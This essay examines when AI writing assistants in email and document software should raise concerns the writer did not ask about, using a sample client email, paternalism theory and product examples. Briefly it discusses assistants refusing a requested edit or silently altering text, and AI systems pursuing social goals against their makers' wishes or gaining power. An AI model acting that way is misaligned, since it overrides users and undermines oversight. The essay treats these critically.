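# When a writing assistant should raise concerns the writer did not ask about

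## Unsolicited concerns in email and document software

An embedded writing assistant is an AI system inside email or document software that can read a draft while a person is writing it. Gmail, Outlook and Word each contain one, and the company Superhuman sells another, Grammarly, that works inside other companies' programs. These assistants can correct spelling and rewrite paragraphs, but they can also detect possible problems the writer never mentioned, such as a sum that doesn't add up, a cruel sentence or somebody else's private data. An unsolicited concern is a comment on a possible problem that the writer did not ask the assistant to look for. Designers of these products have to decide when the assistant should raise one.

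Deciding whether to raise an unsolicited concern is harder in email software than in a chatbot. People usually explain to a chatbot what they want from it, but a draft email is written to someone else. The draft seldom explains who the recipient is, what the two people agreed on the phone last week, or why the writer chose a cold tone. An assistant often needs these facts to tell whether an odd sentence is a mistake.

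The gap in background knowledge has narrowed a little. Gmail's "Help me write" feature, which drafts or rewrites an email from a short instruction, can now pull relevant details from the writer's Gmail and Google Drive, according to Google's *Improvements To Help Me Write in Gmail* (2026). But Google states on its help page that it uses this information to improve drafts only when the writer uses the feature, so an unsolicited comment in Gmail may have to be made without it.

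### An example email

Suppose a project manager has written the email below to a client and then asks the assistant for one thing, to shorten it.

> Hi Priya,
>
> Thanks for bearing with us while we put the figures together. As we discussed, the second phase comes to £4,200 for design, £3,150 for installation and £2,900 for testing, so £12,250 in total. Sorry it has taken a while. Martin was supposed to do this last week, but he is useless with anything involving numbers. We will have everything delivered by 14 March. The schedule is attached, and I have left our earlier thread about site access below in case you need it.

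The three items add up to £10,250, so the email overstates the price by £2,000. The attached schedule puts delivery at 28 March. Martin is a colleague, and the client will see him called useless. The thread at the bottom includes another customer's home address.

These problems call for different kinds of knowledge. Anyone can check the total from the draft alone, but checking the date requires opening the attachment. The manager typed the remark about Martin on purpose and may well mean it. The address belongs to someone outside the conversation, and the manager may have forgotten it is there, since people rarely reread the old messages under a reply.

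### Four possible responses

An assistant that has detected a problem can respond in four ways. The wrong total shows how they differ.

- **Silence.** The assistant shortens the email and carries £12,250 over into the new version without comment.
- **A flag** is a notice that points out a possible problem and leaves the text unchanged. Here it might read: "The three items add up to £10,250."
- **An offer to revise** is proposed replacement wording that enters the text only if the writer accepts it, for example a button that would swap the total for £10,250.
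- **An unrequested change** is an edit the assistant makes to the text without being asked for that edit. The shortened email simply comes back with £10,250 in it.

The further down this list a response is, the more the assistant has to get right. Suppose the manager had mistyped the testing fee, which was really £4,900. The total of £12,250 would then be correct, but the draft would look the same as if the total were wrong. Pointing out that the figures disagree would be accurate in both cases, but "correcting" the total in this one would cost the manager's company £2,000.

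Real products often combine these responses. New Outlook flags a misspelled word with a coloured underline and offers possible corrections once the writer selects the word, according to Microsoft's support site. Gmail's Autocorrect setting goes further by replacing the word itself. Google's *Fix spelling & grammar as you type in Gmail* explains that the new word is underlined for a while and the writer can click Undo. The Undo link makes this unrequested change easier to reverse, but the new word stays if the writer doesn't notice it.

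The request to shorten makes one of the boundaries less clear, because it gives the assistant permission to cut, and the sentence about Martin is an obvious candidate since the client doesn't need it. If the assistant drops the sentence for that reason and without comment, it has arguably done what the manager asked, but the manager may never realise that the insult nearly went out. Correcting the total is more clearly outside the request, because changing £12,250 to £10,250 doesn't shorten anything.

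### How much the writer asked for

Whether a writer has solicited a comment is a matter of degree. A writer who is just typing has asked for nothing. A writer who makes a narrow request, such as "shorten this", has asked for a specific change to the text. A general request for feedback ("anything wrong with this before I send it?") covers all four problems in the example, so an assistant that mentioned only the length would not have answered it. A writer can also give a standing instruction in advance, such as "always check my figures".

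Narrow requests, such as the manager's request to shorten the example email, are the difficult case. The assistant has to process every line of the draft to shorten it, including the wrong total, but the manager didn't ask it to check for errors. "Shorten this" could mean "do this and nothing else", or it could just be the task the manager had in mind.

In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) present a system that comments on a draft according to instructions the writer sets in advance. Sixteen people used it for a week on their own writing. They set up "partners" by describing a role, picking events that could prompt a comment (a pause, a finished sentence, a selected passage) and adding a condition in plain words. One partner suggested evidence when the writer paused and the text called for an example. Suggestions appeared in a panel beside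 the draft, where the writer could ignore them, use them as inspiration or have the system apply them. Participants used the set-up to plan for difficulties they expected, but they still ignored many suggestions to avoid losing their flow.

That last finding comes from a small group who had designed their own interruptions, so they were probably unusually receptive to them. A standing instruction seems to show what kind of comment the writer wants, but not whether they want it at a given moment.

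When a company turns a feature on by default, the writer has not asked for it. Writers who leave it on may like it, or they may never have found the setting that turns it off.

### From spelling underlines to language models

Software was commenting on people's writing unasked before language models existed. Word began underlining misspelled words with red wavy lines in 1995, and most people now barely think of this as an interruption. The line is small, it appears where the problem is, and the writer can ignore it without having to dismiss it.

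Microsoft's next experiment, the Office Assistant, went much worse. It arrived with Office 97 as a cartoon paperclip that almost everyone called Clippy. When a person typed "Dear" at the top of a Word document and pressed Enter, the paperclip appeared with a message saying that they seemed to be writing a letter and offering help. Office Watch's *Clippy at 30* (2026) traces part of the design to Lumiere, a Microsoft Research project that used probability to estimate what a user was trying to do. Its leader, Eric Horvitz, also published a rule for deciding when software should act unasked. Steven Sinofsky, who ran the Office 97 design team, later explained that every workplace depended on a local expert who understood Word, and that Clippy was meant to be a software version of that person. Microsoft switched the paperclip off by default in 2001 and removed it in Office 2007.

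Office Watch, an independent newsletter critical of Microsoft, lists complaints that Clippy interrupted people, gave canned answers, was hard to switch off, and kept offering experienced users tips they had already refused. It gives no survey figures. Little of the list concerns wrong guesses about what people were doing. Someone who types "Dear Sir" is usually writing a letter, so Clippy's guess was usually right, but it had nothing to add that the writer needed.

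Clippy's letter prompt wasn't strictly an unsolicited concern, because nothing was wrong with the letter. Neither are text predictions, the grey words that appear ahead of the cursor and guess the rest of a sentence, because they continue the text without commenting on it. They are still relevant because they also appear unasked, and Microsoft has been scaling them back. They first shipped with no off switch, according to Office Watch's *Text Predictions Now Off by Default in Word and Outlook* (2026). Microsoft turned them off by default in new Outlook, Outlook on the web and Outlook mobile in July 2025, and announced the same change for Word and the remaining versions of Outlook in September 2026. It told customers that people generally prefer to type their own text. Microsoft's announcement, *Text predictions now off by default in Word and Outlook*, lists "reducing unwanted interruptions"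 as one of the benefits.

Language models widened the range of problems that software can point out unasked. A spelling checker compares words with a dictionary, and Clippy reacted to cues such as "Dear". In 2022, Google Docs went beyond plain errors and began to warn some writers about wording that readers might find non-inclusive. A current model can recognize that the prices in the example email don't add up, the remark about Martin is unkind and the address belongs to somebody else.

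### What current products do without a request

Products have advanced much less than the models have. Zhang and colleagues found that the help writing tools offer unprompted is mostly text prediction and grammar checking, and that writers usually have to press a button or type a prompt to get help with ideas or revision. The main email and document products of late 2026 largely fit that description.

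Gmail marks possible spelling and grammar errors as the writer types, and the writer can turn each check off. A newer feature called Proofread suggests tighter phrasing, active verbs, different sentence structure and other word choices (Google, *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail*, 2026). According to the technology site Chrome Unboxed, the suggestions appear as faint underlines, and the writer clicks to accept them. Proofread is available only to subscribers and eligible workplace plans (Google, *Learn about Gemini features in Gmail*). Individual users can switch it off, but administrators cannot control it, according to Devicebase's repost of the announcement, *Proofread your email with Gemini in Gmail* (2026).

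"Help me write" does nothing until the writer types an instruction or picks a preset such as "Shorten". In November 2026, Google began extending it to all adult users of Workspace, its package for schools and businesses, and described it as on by default (Google, 2026). That phrase can mislead because it means only that the "Help me write" button is available, whereas Proofread shows suggestions in the draft when it is on.

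Outlook and Word also underline spelling and grammar errors unasked. According to Microsoft's *How to spell check before sending emails in Outlook*, Outlook suggests style changes in real time too, and a fuller review opens in a side pane when the writer selects it. Word makes some changes automatically, such as adding capital letters that the writer never typed and turning asterisks into bullet points, according to Office Watch. Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, can apply every spelling and grammar correction in a Word web document at once, if GoPomelo's *Microsoft 365 Insights* (2025), a software reseller's digest, is correct. Office Watch complains that Copilot now pops up across Office with Clippy's "uninvited enthusiasm".

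Two recent additions to Outlook are closer to the example email. One is a spelling check that runs when the writer presses Send. If corrections are outstanding, a box offers "Check" or "Send anyway". Topedia Blog's *New Outlook and Outlook Web can now check spelling automatically before sending* (2026) reports that the check is off by default, so each user who enables it is giving Outlook a standing instruction. Endicott's *Microsoft Outlook will soon save you from troublesome typos* (2026) notes that classic Outlook has had the setting for years. WinFuture's *Outlook soll Tippfehler vor dem Versand bald automatisch abfangen* (2026), a German news report, covers the check alongside the change to text predictions, with Microsoft offering less help while people type and an optional check once they have finished.

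The other addition is a warning for people about to answer an outdated email. Microsoft was preparing it in July 2026, according to *Outlook will soon warn you before you answer an outdated email* (Mangalam, 2026). A reply can be well written and still be a mistake because the conversation has moved on. The wrong delivery date in the example is a similar mistake, since the sentence reads well and only the schedule shows that it is false.

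Grammarly is harder to classify. Its home page, *Free AI Writing Assistance*, advertises proofreading, tone suggestions, one-click paragraph rewrites and separate "agents", including one called Reader Reactions. The rewrites require a click, while proofreading has long worked by underlining text as people type. Grammarly's maker, Superhuman, doesn't say on that page whether the tone suggestions and agents start unasked.

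Since August 2026, Anthropic's Claude has been able to draft and send Gmail messages for people on paid plans. TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* explains that the user must first ask for the reply, although its headline describes Claude as sending email "without asking for permission". Claude then asks for approval before sending, unless the user has changed that setting. In company accounts, administrators decide whether members may change it. With approval switched off, the user may never see the draft, and a concern flagged in it would not reach anyone before the email was sent.

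If the project manager pressed "Shorten" in Gmail today, the email would probably get shorter but keep the wrong total. The spelling checks would find nothing, because every word is spelled correctly. Proofread might tighten a sentence or two. None of the features described above is meant to check the total against the items, check the promised date against the attachment, or look for a stranger's address in the quoted thread. The models behind these features can add three numbers, so the choice of what to comment on unasked is mostly a product decision. So far, Google and Microsoft have mostly limited such comments to how the text is written.

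## Autonomy, paternalism and harm to other people

The project manager asked only for a shorter email, and adults normally decide what goes into their own letters, so an assistant that notices the three prices are added up wrongly still needs a reason to mention it. It could have four possible reasons to raise a concern: the draft may contain a slip that defeats the writer's own aim, expose the writer to a risk they may have chosen to take, harm somebody else, or merely clash with the taste or values of the assistant's designers. These reasons justify very different amounts of interference, and the example email contains an example of each.

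### Four grounds for speaking

The wrong total is a slip. The manager wants to tell Priya the price, but the email has a different one. Anyone can see this mistake without judging whether the manager's aim is good. The delivery date is probably a slip too.

The remark about Martin is a risk to the manager who wrote it. Priya may doubt figures from a firm that lets someone "useless with anything involving numbers" do its pricing, and the total in the email would give her good reason to. Martin may also see the email. But the manager included the remark on purpose, perhaps because Priya has complained about Martin before and the manager wants to show her that they listened.

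The home address in the quoted thread could harm the other customer, who, as far as the draft shows, never agreed to let Priya know where they live. The manager may be relaxed about sharing it, but the customer would bear the risk.

The apology for the delay is a matter of taste. Some people think apologies make business emails sound weak, and others consider them good manners. An assistant asked to shorten the email may drop the apology. If it commented that apologising makes the manager sound unsure, it would only be passing on somebody else's preference.

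The ground for raising a problem can depend on what the manager knows. If the manager has misremembered the schedule, 14 March is a slip. If the manager knows the schedule says 28 March and promises the earlier date to keep Priya happy, the manager is risking the firm's reputation and harming Priya, who may book her own staff around that date. The draft looks the same in both cases. Concerns about the total and the remark about Martin also rest on more than one ground, since Priya may pay £2,000 too much and Martin isn't there to answer the insult.

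An assistant that can't tell which ground for raising a concern applies can often choose wording that suits all of them. For example, "The attached schedule gives 28 March" is useful to a manager who forgot the date and also fair to one who remembered it. "You have made a mistake about the date" is right only if the error was unintentional.

### Mill on warning and preventing

Much of the vocabulary for this problem goes back to John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Its central claim, the harm principle, is that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to other people, and that the adult's own good is not a sufficient reason. In the last chapter, Mill restates it as two maxims, that people do not answer to society for actions that concern only their own interests, and that they do answer for actions that damage the interests of others.

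The first maxim leaves a lot of room for comment, because Mill says other people may still respond to a person's private choices with "advice, instruction, persuasion" and, if necessary, by keeping away. Elsewhere he allows people to press advice on someone who doesn't want it, provided that person remains the final judge. He even wished people would point out each other's faults more freely than politeness allowed. So on Mill's view, an assistant may flag a concern even when the writing would harm no one else. The same reasoning doesn't cover changes the writer didn't request, and his best-known example helps to explain why.

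Mill argues that if a man is about to cross a bridge that is certainly unsafe, and there is no time to warn him, anyone may seize him and turn him back. This does not really infringe his liberty, Mill says, because liberty means doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river". The argument depends on both the certainty and the lack of time. When there is only a danger of harm, Mill thinks only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk, so others should warn him and let him go, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

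Even for the clearest slip in the email, the total that doesn't add up, Mill's argument supports flagging the problem rather than changing the total to £10,250 unasked. The manager doesn't want to misquote the price, just as the person in Mill's bridge example doesn't want to fall. But there is nearly always time to warn someone about a draft, because the email hasn't been sent, and the assistant can't be certain the total is wrong, because the mistake may be in the testing fee. Autocorrect needs a different defence, probably that the stakes are tiny and the writer can undo the change.

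Mill also thinks the law may force sellers to label poisons, because the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are dangerous. This is about the best argument for a flag, and it applies well to the total and the address but poorly to the remark about Martin, because the manager already knows the remark is unkind and a flag would add no fact. Labels also don't interrupt the buyer, whereas a flag can interrupt a writer who is in the middle of a difficult paragraph and may well wish not to know something until later.

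Mill was worried about governments and public opinion, but his reason for trusting individuals also applies to a software company. He thought that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than any outsider can, so outsiders who interfere in someone's private affairs will probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place. An assistant that has read one draft has very little information about how the manager, Martin and Priya get on.

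### Soft and hard paternalism

Gerald Dworkin, the philosopher who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002), offers a definition with three conditions. X acts paternalistically towards Y by doing, or not doing, some act Z when:

1. Z interferes with the liberty or autonomy of Y;
2. X does so without Y's consent;
3. X does so only because X believes that Z will improve Y's welfare (or keep it from getting worse), or otherwise promote Y's interests, values or good.

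Suppose the assistant deletes the sentence about Martin to save the manager from embarrassment and doesn't mention it. It has interfered with the manager's control over the message for the manager's own good, and the manager, by asking for a shorter message, consented to this at most partially. That is paternalism, or close to it. If the assistant deletes the sentence to spare Martin's feelings instead, the third condition isn't met. The assistant has still interfered, but the justification now has to be that it prevented harm to someone else.

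Dworkin admits that the third condition is awkward because people often act for several reasons at once. Software makes it more awkward because it isn't obvious what a model "believes" about the manager's welfare. The definition is therefore easier to apply to the company that chose the behaviour. That company may have added a warning to protect writers, avoid complaints or sell a subscription, and very likely for a mixture of these reasons.

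Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions, so silence can meet it too. One of his examples is a doctor who keeps the truth about an illness from a patient. An assistant would be doing something similar if it noticed the wrong total and kept quiet because the manager seemed stressed. Keeping quiet because nobody had asked would not be paternalistic, since the assistant wouldn't be withholding the fact for the manager's benefit.

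Philosophers who accept some paternalism disagree about how much. Soft paternalism means interfering with a choice for the person's own good only where the choice may be uninformed or involuntary, while hard paternalism means interfering even where it is informed and voluntary. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the soft version in *Harm to Self* (1986). As Dworkin summarises it, when someone isn't acting fully voluntarily, other people may step in to provide information or point out faults in the person's reasoning, but they must respect any voluntary choice the person then makes. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, draws the line in nearly the same place, at actions that the person did not choose "in a substantially voluntary way".

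Dworkin uses a version of Mill's bridge example to distinguish soft from hard paternalism. A man who speaks only Japanese is about to cross a damaged bridge, and nobody there can warn him in his language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A hard paternalist might stop him anyway.

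Soft paternalism fairly clearly supports flagging the remark about Martin once and then leaving it. A manager who keeps the sentence after being told "Priya will see the comment about Martin" has made an informed choice, and a second flag at the moment of sending would just dispute that choice. Refusing to shorten the email until the remark is gone would be hard paternalism. So would quietly softening it to "Martin was delayed", which would also make the manager say something false.

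Even the first flag has little support on this ground, because the manager doesn't seem confused about anything. Anger is probably the best argument for it, since Mill's exception for people too agitated to reflect might cover a furious email that someone writes at night and regrets the next morning. But people also have good reasons to write angry emails, and software that treated anger as a sign of impaired judgment would interrupt many justified complaints.

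Dworkin draws another distinction, whose name is easy to confuse with this one's. A weak paternalist interferes only with the means people choose, when those means will defeat their own ends. A strong paternalist also interferes with ends that seem mistaken or irrational. In Dworkin's shorthand, the weak paternalist corrects mistakes about facts but not mistakes about values. Roughly, the wrong total is a matter of fact and the apology is a matter of values.

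Some comments combine weak and strong paternalism. Google Docs' warnings about non-inclusive wording rest partly on the factual claim that some readers will dislike a word, and partly on the view that the writer should care. A flag that gave only the fact, which the writer may have wrong, would be closer to weak paternalism than one that recommended a replacement as the better word.

### Whether a flag can be paternalistic

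A simple defence of flags is that the writer can ignore them, so they don't interfere with anything and can't be paternalistic. Dworkin's entry gives this some support, since it says that philosophers normally contrast paternalism with providing information and giving good arguments. *Escaping Paternalism Book Club Part 5*, a blog post about a book critical of paternalism, calls it "a silly game" to stretch the word until "We're all paternalists now". One of its examples is satellite navigation, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein counts as a mild form of paternalism even though drivers almost always choose to use it.

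The navigation example supports raising unrequested concerns less than it first appears to, because the driver chose to switch navigation on. A manager who has told the assistant to check every figure has made a similar choice, but one whose software began commenting after an update hasn't.

There are three replies to the defence, some better than others. One is that a writer has to notice a flag before ignoring it, so every flag takes some attention. *Internal and External Paternalism* uses a broader definition than Dworkin's, under which interfering with a person's decision-making can be paternalistic even if the interference is merely indifferent to what the person prefers. A distracting flag could qualify. But a ringing phone also interferes with decision-making, and even the broader definition requires that the interference be for the person's own good. Lost attention seems better treated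 as a drawback to weigh against the comment's benefit than as a violation of autonomy.

Another reply is that an unsolicited comment implies that the writer isn't competent. George Tsai's *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism* (2014) argues that even offering someone good reasons can be paternalistic when the motive is distrust of their ability to recognise or weigh the reasons that bear on their own good. Offering reasons out of such distrust can insult the person and intrude on them. According to *Paternalistic persuasion*, an article about doctors and patients, persuasion is paternalistic on Tsai's account only if it also gets in the way of the other person's independent reasoning. A flag that appears while a manager is still working out a sum might do so, if the manager was going to check the figures anyway.

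Duncan (2025), in *I Thought We Were Friends!*, describes a case that tests this idea. Phelipé, a student, has worked hard for tomorrow's exam and is thinking of going to a party. He has recently resolved to put his education first and wants a chance to prove it. His friend Alex lists the times he stayed out too late in the past and says the evidence suggests he will do it again. Alex only gives reasons, and decent ones, but something seems wrong. Duncan finds that the usual complaints don't quite explain it. Phelipé has already had time to think, his evenings are a friend's business, and it's unclear that Alex is trying to replace his judgment. Duncan looks for the explanation in the care, vulnerability and trust between friends, who may owe each other the benefit of the doubt even against the evidence.

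An assistant isn't a friend, so it probably can't let the manager down in that way, but it could still repeat Alex's argument. If it wrote "You often get totals wrong", it would be using the manager's record as grounds for doubting them. "The three items add up to £10,250" would also lead the manager to check the figures, but it is only about the email.

People may infer distrust even where there is none. According to Cambridge Judge Business School's description of a study of advice at work, employees know why they received advice they asked for, but unsolicited advice makes them wonder about the adviser's motives. The advisers were people, and software may or may not provoke the same suspicion or reactance (resistance to advice because it feels like a threat to one's freedom to choose).

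Tsai's critics disagree with him in ways that matter for design. *Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017) accepts that offering reasons can be objectionable but argues that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. If that is correct, then once a writer has turned off comments on tone, another comment on tone is wrong even if it is accurate. *Paternalistic persuasion* separates convincing, which means giving arguments without manipulation, from persuading, and holds that only persuading is generally paternalistic. Showing only the sum counts as convincing. A notice that "clients lose trust in firms that criticise their own staff", next to a large Remove button, is harder to classify.

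Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of ideal rational persuasion, and argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic. Epistemic paternalism is, roughly, interfering in other people's inquiry for their own benefit, so that they end up with better beliefs. A stock example is a judge who keeps misleading evidence from a jury. The idea fits writing well, since people often find out what they think by drafting. An assistant that withheld a weak source from someone writing a report, in case the writer believed it, would be steering the inquiry even if every sentence it showed was true.

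The reply about selection and framing is the hardest for defenders of flags to answer. An assistant that finds four problems in the example email and mentions one has decided which one the manager will think about. If it mentions only Martin, the manager may fix that sentence and send the wrong price with more confidence, because the draft now seems to have passed a check. Thomas Mitchell, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that advertisers and political campaigns can mislead an audience by choosing who sees which arguments, even if they use only rational persuasion. Mitchell et al. (2024) argue more generally that online settings are especially prone to wrongful rational persuasion.

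An assistant can also raise concerns selectively. For example, it could question harsh wording in complaints about the company that made it but let harsh complaints about other companies through. Any single flag might be reasonable, and no single writer could detect the pattern because each sees only their own flags.

Some framing is unavoidable, because an assistant has to choose some wording for any comment and some position for any button. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler make a similar point in defence of nudges, which arrange choices so that people are more likely to pick what is good for them. Dworkin thinks the important questions are whether nudges manipulate people and whether that makes them objectionable. The assistant can leave the manager to judge the remark by writing "Priya will see this sentence" instead of "This may damage your professional image", which already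 contains a judgment.

The quick defence therefore works for little besides slips. Plainly flagging the total helps the manager do what they were trying to do, and is paternalism only under a very loose definition. Commenting on a risk the writer has chosen to take can be paternalistic, particularly when the assistant repeats the comment or words it to push the writer one way.

### What lawyers and editors volunteer

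Being right doesn't always entitle someone to speak. Herstein (2017), in *Understanding Standing*, discusses the norms that govern when people may interfere in others' affairs and when those others may disregard the interference even though it is correct. In his example, the president of Turkey condemns the Syrian leader for using chemical weapons while the Turkish army is suspected of using them too. The condemnation is right, but the Syrian leader can deflect it as hypocritical.

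Standing often comes from a role. Duncan compares a friend, who cares about someone's overall well-being, with a tutor, who cares about a pupil's confidence mainly because it affects the pupil's work. Advisory professions have developed written rules or customs about what advisers should raise unasked, and two of these professions are similar enough to an embedded writing assistant to be useful comparisons.

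For American lawyers, the main text is Rule 2.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which individual states adopt as their own. Under the official comment in Minnesota's version, the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 2.1 Advisor*, a lawyer is generally not expected to give advice until the client asks. But when a lawyer knows that a client is planning something related to the lawyer's work that is likely to have substantial adverse legal consequences for the client, the duty to keep the client informed may require the lawyer to offer advice. In other cases, a lawyer may volunteer advice that appears to be in the client's interest, but ordinarily has no duty to investigate the client's affairs or to give advice the client has said is unwanted.

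If an assistant followed this rule for the example email, it would have something close to a duty to point out the wrong total. It knows that the figures disagree, the amount is large for a job of this size, and the figures are in the text it is shortening. Mentioning the remark about Martin would be optional, and the assistant wouldn't raise the apology. The address is an odder case because the comment concerns consequences for the client. The other customer's privacy would count only indirectly, because a leak could get the manager's firm into legal trouble.

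Rule 2.1 also lets lawyers refer to moral, economic, social and political factors when they give advice. Ratnaswamy (2018), in *The Lawyer as Advisor on “Other Considerations”*, compares the rule with the Restatement of the Law Governing Lawyers, an influential summary of American law. Under the Restatement's comments, such advice is particularly appropriate when the client reasonably appears to be unaware of a consideration or its importance. The Minnesota text also covers clients who ask for purely technical advice. A lawyer may accept that request from an experienced client, but may have to tell an inexperienced one that more is at stake.

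A request to "shorten this" is a bit like a request for technical advice. A manager who sends forty quotes a month probably wants only the shortening, while a trainee sending a first quote might be glad to hear about the quoted thread. An assistant may not be able to tell them apart, and a trainee may not enjoy being treated as one. The legal sources don't help much with such borderline cases. Ratnaswamy found few court or ethics opinions on the subject and suspects that lawyers seldom face a lawsuit or complaint over it.

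Copy-editors handle most of this with the author query, a short note beside the text in which they ask the author to confirm or reconsider something. An editor usually corrects a plain spelling mistake without comment but queries a date that conflicts with another date, since either could be wrong. Editors normally send the author or publisher a query about suspected libel or plagiarism too. Rewording the passage wouldn't solve the problem and might hide it, because a paraphrase of a stolen paragraph is still plagiarism and is harder to spot. The query is probably the closest human equivalent of the flag. It suits the example email better than the lawyer's rule does, because editors have to think about the people a text describes as well as the person who wrote it.

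The comparison with lawyers and editors fails in several places. A lawyer and a client agree on what the lawyer will do, and an editor and an author agree on how thorough the edit will be. The comment for lawyers can refer to advice "related to the representation" because the representation has been agreed, but the manager only clicked "Shorten", which doesn't establish whether the assistant should check the arithmetic. Lawyers and editors can also ask questions before they advise, and they often know their clients well. An assistant may have only the draft and its attachment, which is a reason for it to state what it sees and leave the conclusion to the writer.

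The largest difference between a writing assistant and a human adviser such as a lawyer is scale. A lawyer who gives too much moral advice annoys one client at a time, but the same model may read drafts for millions of people, and its slight preference for cheerful emails could start to change how many of them write. People also disagree about whether unasked advice is welcome. An expert in The Irish Times' *How to advise without losing friends and vexing people* (2024) notes that some cultures expect elders to advise the young unprompted, while people in individualistic Western societies may hear unsolicited advice as intrusive or as a claim to superiority. A single default setting can't suit everyone, though the problem is much worse for comments on taste than for corrections to arithmetic.

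### Serving the user or acting as a good citizen

An assistant could advise in the writer's interest, as lawyers do for their clients. On this view the assistant is the writer's tool, and any concern for Martin or the other customer has to come from the manager, who signs the email and answers for it. OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, leans this way by forbidding the assistant to pursue benefit to society as a goal of its own. This view has some merit, because people say things in private correspondence that they would never say in public, and few of them would want a third party commenting on how they should treat their colleagues.

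Forethought's *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant* argues that AI systems should have "proactive prosocial drives", meaning dispositions to benefit people other than the user, even when doing so makes the system slightly less helpful to the user. Refusing harmful requests isn't enough. It gives the examples of a delivery driver who notices that an elderly resident hasn't collected the post for days and knocks on the door, and a contractor who points out a safety flaw in a design that could affect the public.

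The main argument is that AI systems will do so much of the world's work that even mild tendencies will add up. This argument is mostly about larger dangers, such as wars, biological weapons and extreme concentrations of power. It applies only slightly to a stray address in an email, though it still matters somewhat because so many emails include an old thread.

One worry is that the companies making these systems could use them to spread their own values. Forethought replies that the drives should be uncontroversial and public. To judge what is uncontroversial, it suggests imagining asking all users how they would want the models to behave in every situation, including when somebody else is using them. The test works well for the address, because everyone who sends email is sometimes the stranger further down the thread, and most people would presumably accept an occasional flag in return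 for the same protection.

The test gives a less definite answer about Martin. Few people want a colleague to insult them in front of a client, but many want to be able to tell a client frankly why something is late. A reader commenting under the article objected that no social drive is uncontroversial, since each one is an ethical constraint. That seems too strong for a comment about a home address, since it's hard to think who would mind one, but it is a good objection to comments on tone or inclusive language.

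The other worries concern AI systems that pursue social goals against their makers' wishes. A system that cares about good outcomes might try to gain power to bring them about. Well-meant interference could also make it harder to recognise a dangerous system, because people could attribute sabotage to good intentions. Forethought takes both worries seriously and recommends narrow habits over broad goals. It says these habits should rank below rules against deception and against undermining human oversight. Pointing out a stranger's address in a draft is one such narrow habit.

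The worry about evidence is another reason for assistants to flag concerns rather than make unrequested changes. If assistants never change a text for the public good without saying so, any hidden change is a sign that something has gone wrong.

The two views recommend the same thing for most of the example email. Even an assistant that cares only about the manager would mention the address, because the manager would almost certainly want to know. The views differ once the manager has read the flag and replies "leave it in". An assistant that serves only its user finishes shortening the email, while one that acts as a good citizen might repeat whose address it is, or leave the thread out of its version and tell the manager.

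Mill holds that only damage to others can justify society in interfering, but he warns that it doesn't always do so. Harm to someone else is a better reason than the manager's own interests for the assistant to raise a concern once, and perhaps a second time. It is a much weaker reason for the assistant to go behind the manager's back, for instance by writing to the other customer.

### A suicide note that might be fiction

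Suppose someone opens a new document and writes a page to their sister. In it they apologise, say goodbye, and make it fairly clear that the person writing intends to die. Then they select the text and press "Shorten". The page may be real or a scene from a novel.

Two of the grounds help little here. There is no slip to point out, because the page may do exactly what its writer wants. If it is fiction, objecting to its bleakness would be a matter of taste, and the assistant should keep that to itself. If the note is real, harm to someone else applies, since the sister would suffer terribly. Mill accepted that people can badly hurt their families through what they do to themselves, but he didn't think this justified force unless they also broke a definite obligation. In any case, most people who found such a note would think first about the person who wrote it.

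The case for raising the concern therefore rests almost entirely on the risk to the writer. The chance that the manager had chosen the risk was a reason to hold back about the remark about Martin, but here the chance that the writer has chosen it is a reason to ask. Dworkin's version of the bridge example deals with the same situation, since the man may want to die. Soft and hard paternalists disagree completely about what should happen if he does, but both would stop him to find out. An assistant inside a word processor can do little more than ask, and it can do that without settling their disagreement.

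Asking is justified even if the writer sounds calm and decided. Mill's exception for people who can't reflect properly may apply to somebody in a suicidal crisis, and such crises often pass. Dworkin's entry adds that we would probably all agree to at least a short intervention to find out whether we were depressed and to try to treat it, since we all know that we could become depressed.

When a writer asks for edits to a goodbye letter that could be real or part of a novel, the assistant should raise a concern about the writer, not the prose. It might say that if the letter is about the writer's own life, there are people they can talk to now, give a local crisis line, and offer to continue the edit if the letter is for a story. If the assistant said nothing, it would edit the letter without checking whether the writer is in danger. Offering to revise the letter would be grotesque if it is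 real. Adding a few hopeful lines without being asked would spoil the novel and do nothing for a person in danger.

If the assistant raises a concern with a novelist, the novelist loses a few seconds and may feel slightly watched. Staying silent about a real problem would do far more harm, so speaking is expected to do more good than silence even when a real problem is very unlikely.

Repeating a concern is harder to justify after the writer has answered it. Under soft paternalism, the assistant should accept "it's for a novel", and a novelist who saw the same notice on every page of a book about suicide would have good reason to be angry. But someone at risk could give the same answer. Chapter headings and invented names make fiction more likely but don't prove it, since people write novels about themselves. A reasonable rule might be to accept the answer for that manuscript and ask again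 only if something important changes, such as the writer pasting the page into an email to a real address.

Telling somebody else about a concern is a much larger step than raising it with the writer. If an employer provides the software, an automatic alert could show the writer's manager a private document or a chapter of an unfinished novel. A hard paternalist might accept that if the danger were certain, but it almost never is from a single page of text. Writers who learned of such alerts, including those who most needed the assistant to raise its concern with them, might stop writing about suicide anywhere the software could read it.

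## Detecting a problem in a draft

An assistant with a good reason to raise a concern still has to detect the problem. It can raise a false alarm, by commenting on a draft that has no problem the writer needs to know about, or it can miss, by saying nothing about a draft that does. Shortening the example email without mentioning the £12,250 would be a miss.

When a writing assistant returns a manager's email with the wrong total still in it, the model may have failed to detect that the prices don't add up, or it may have detected the error and left it out of its reply. The manager can't tell which happened, because the email looks the same either way. A developer needs to know, because better detection won't help a model that already detects the error but doesn't mention it.

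### What an assistant can check from the text

The wrong total is one of the easiest problems to detect because all four figures are in the draft. An assistant can also notice that a report gives the launch date as May on one page and June on another, even if it doesn't know which is right.

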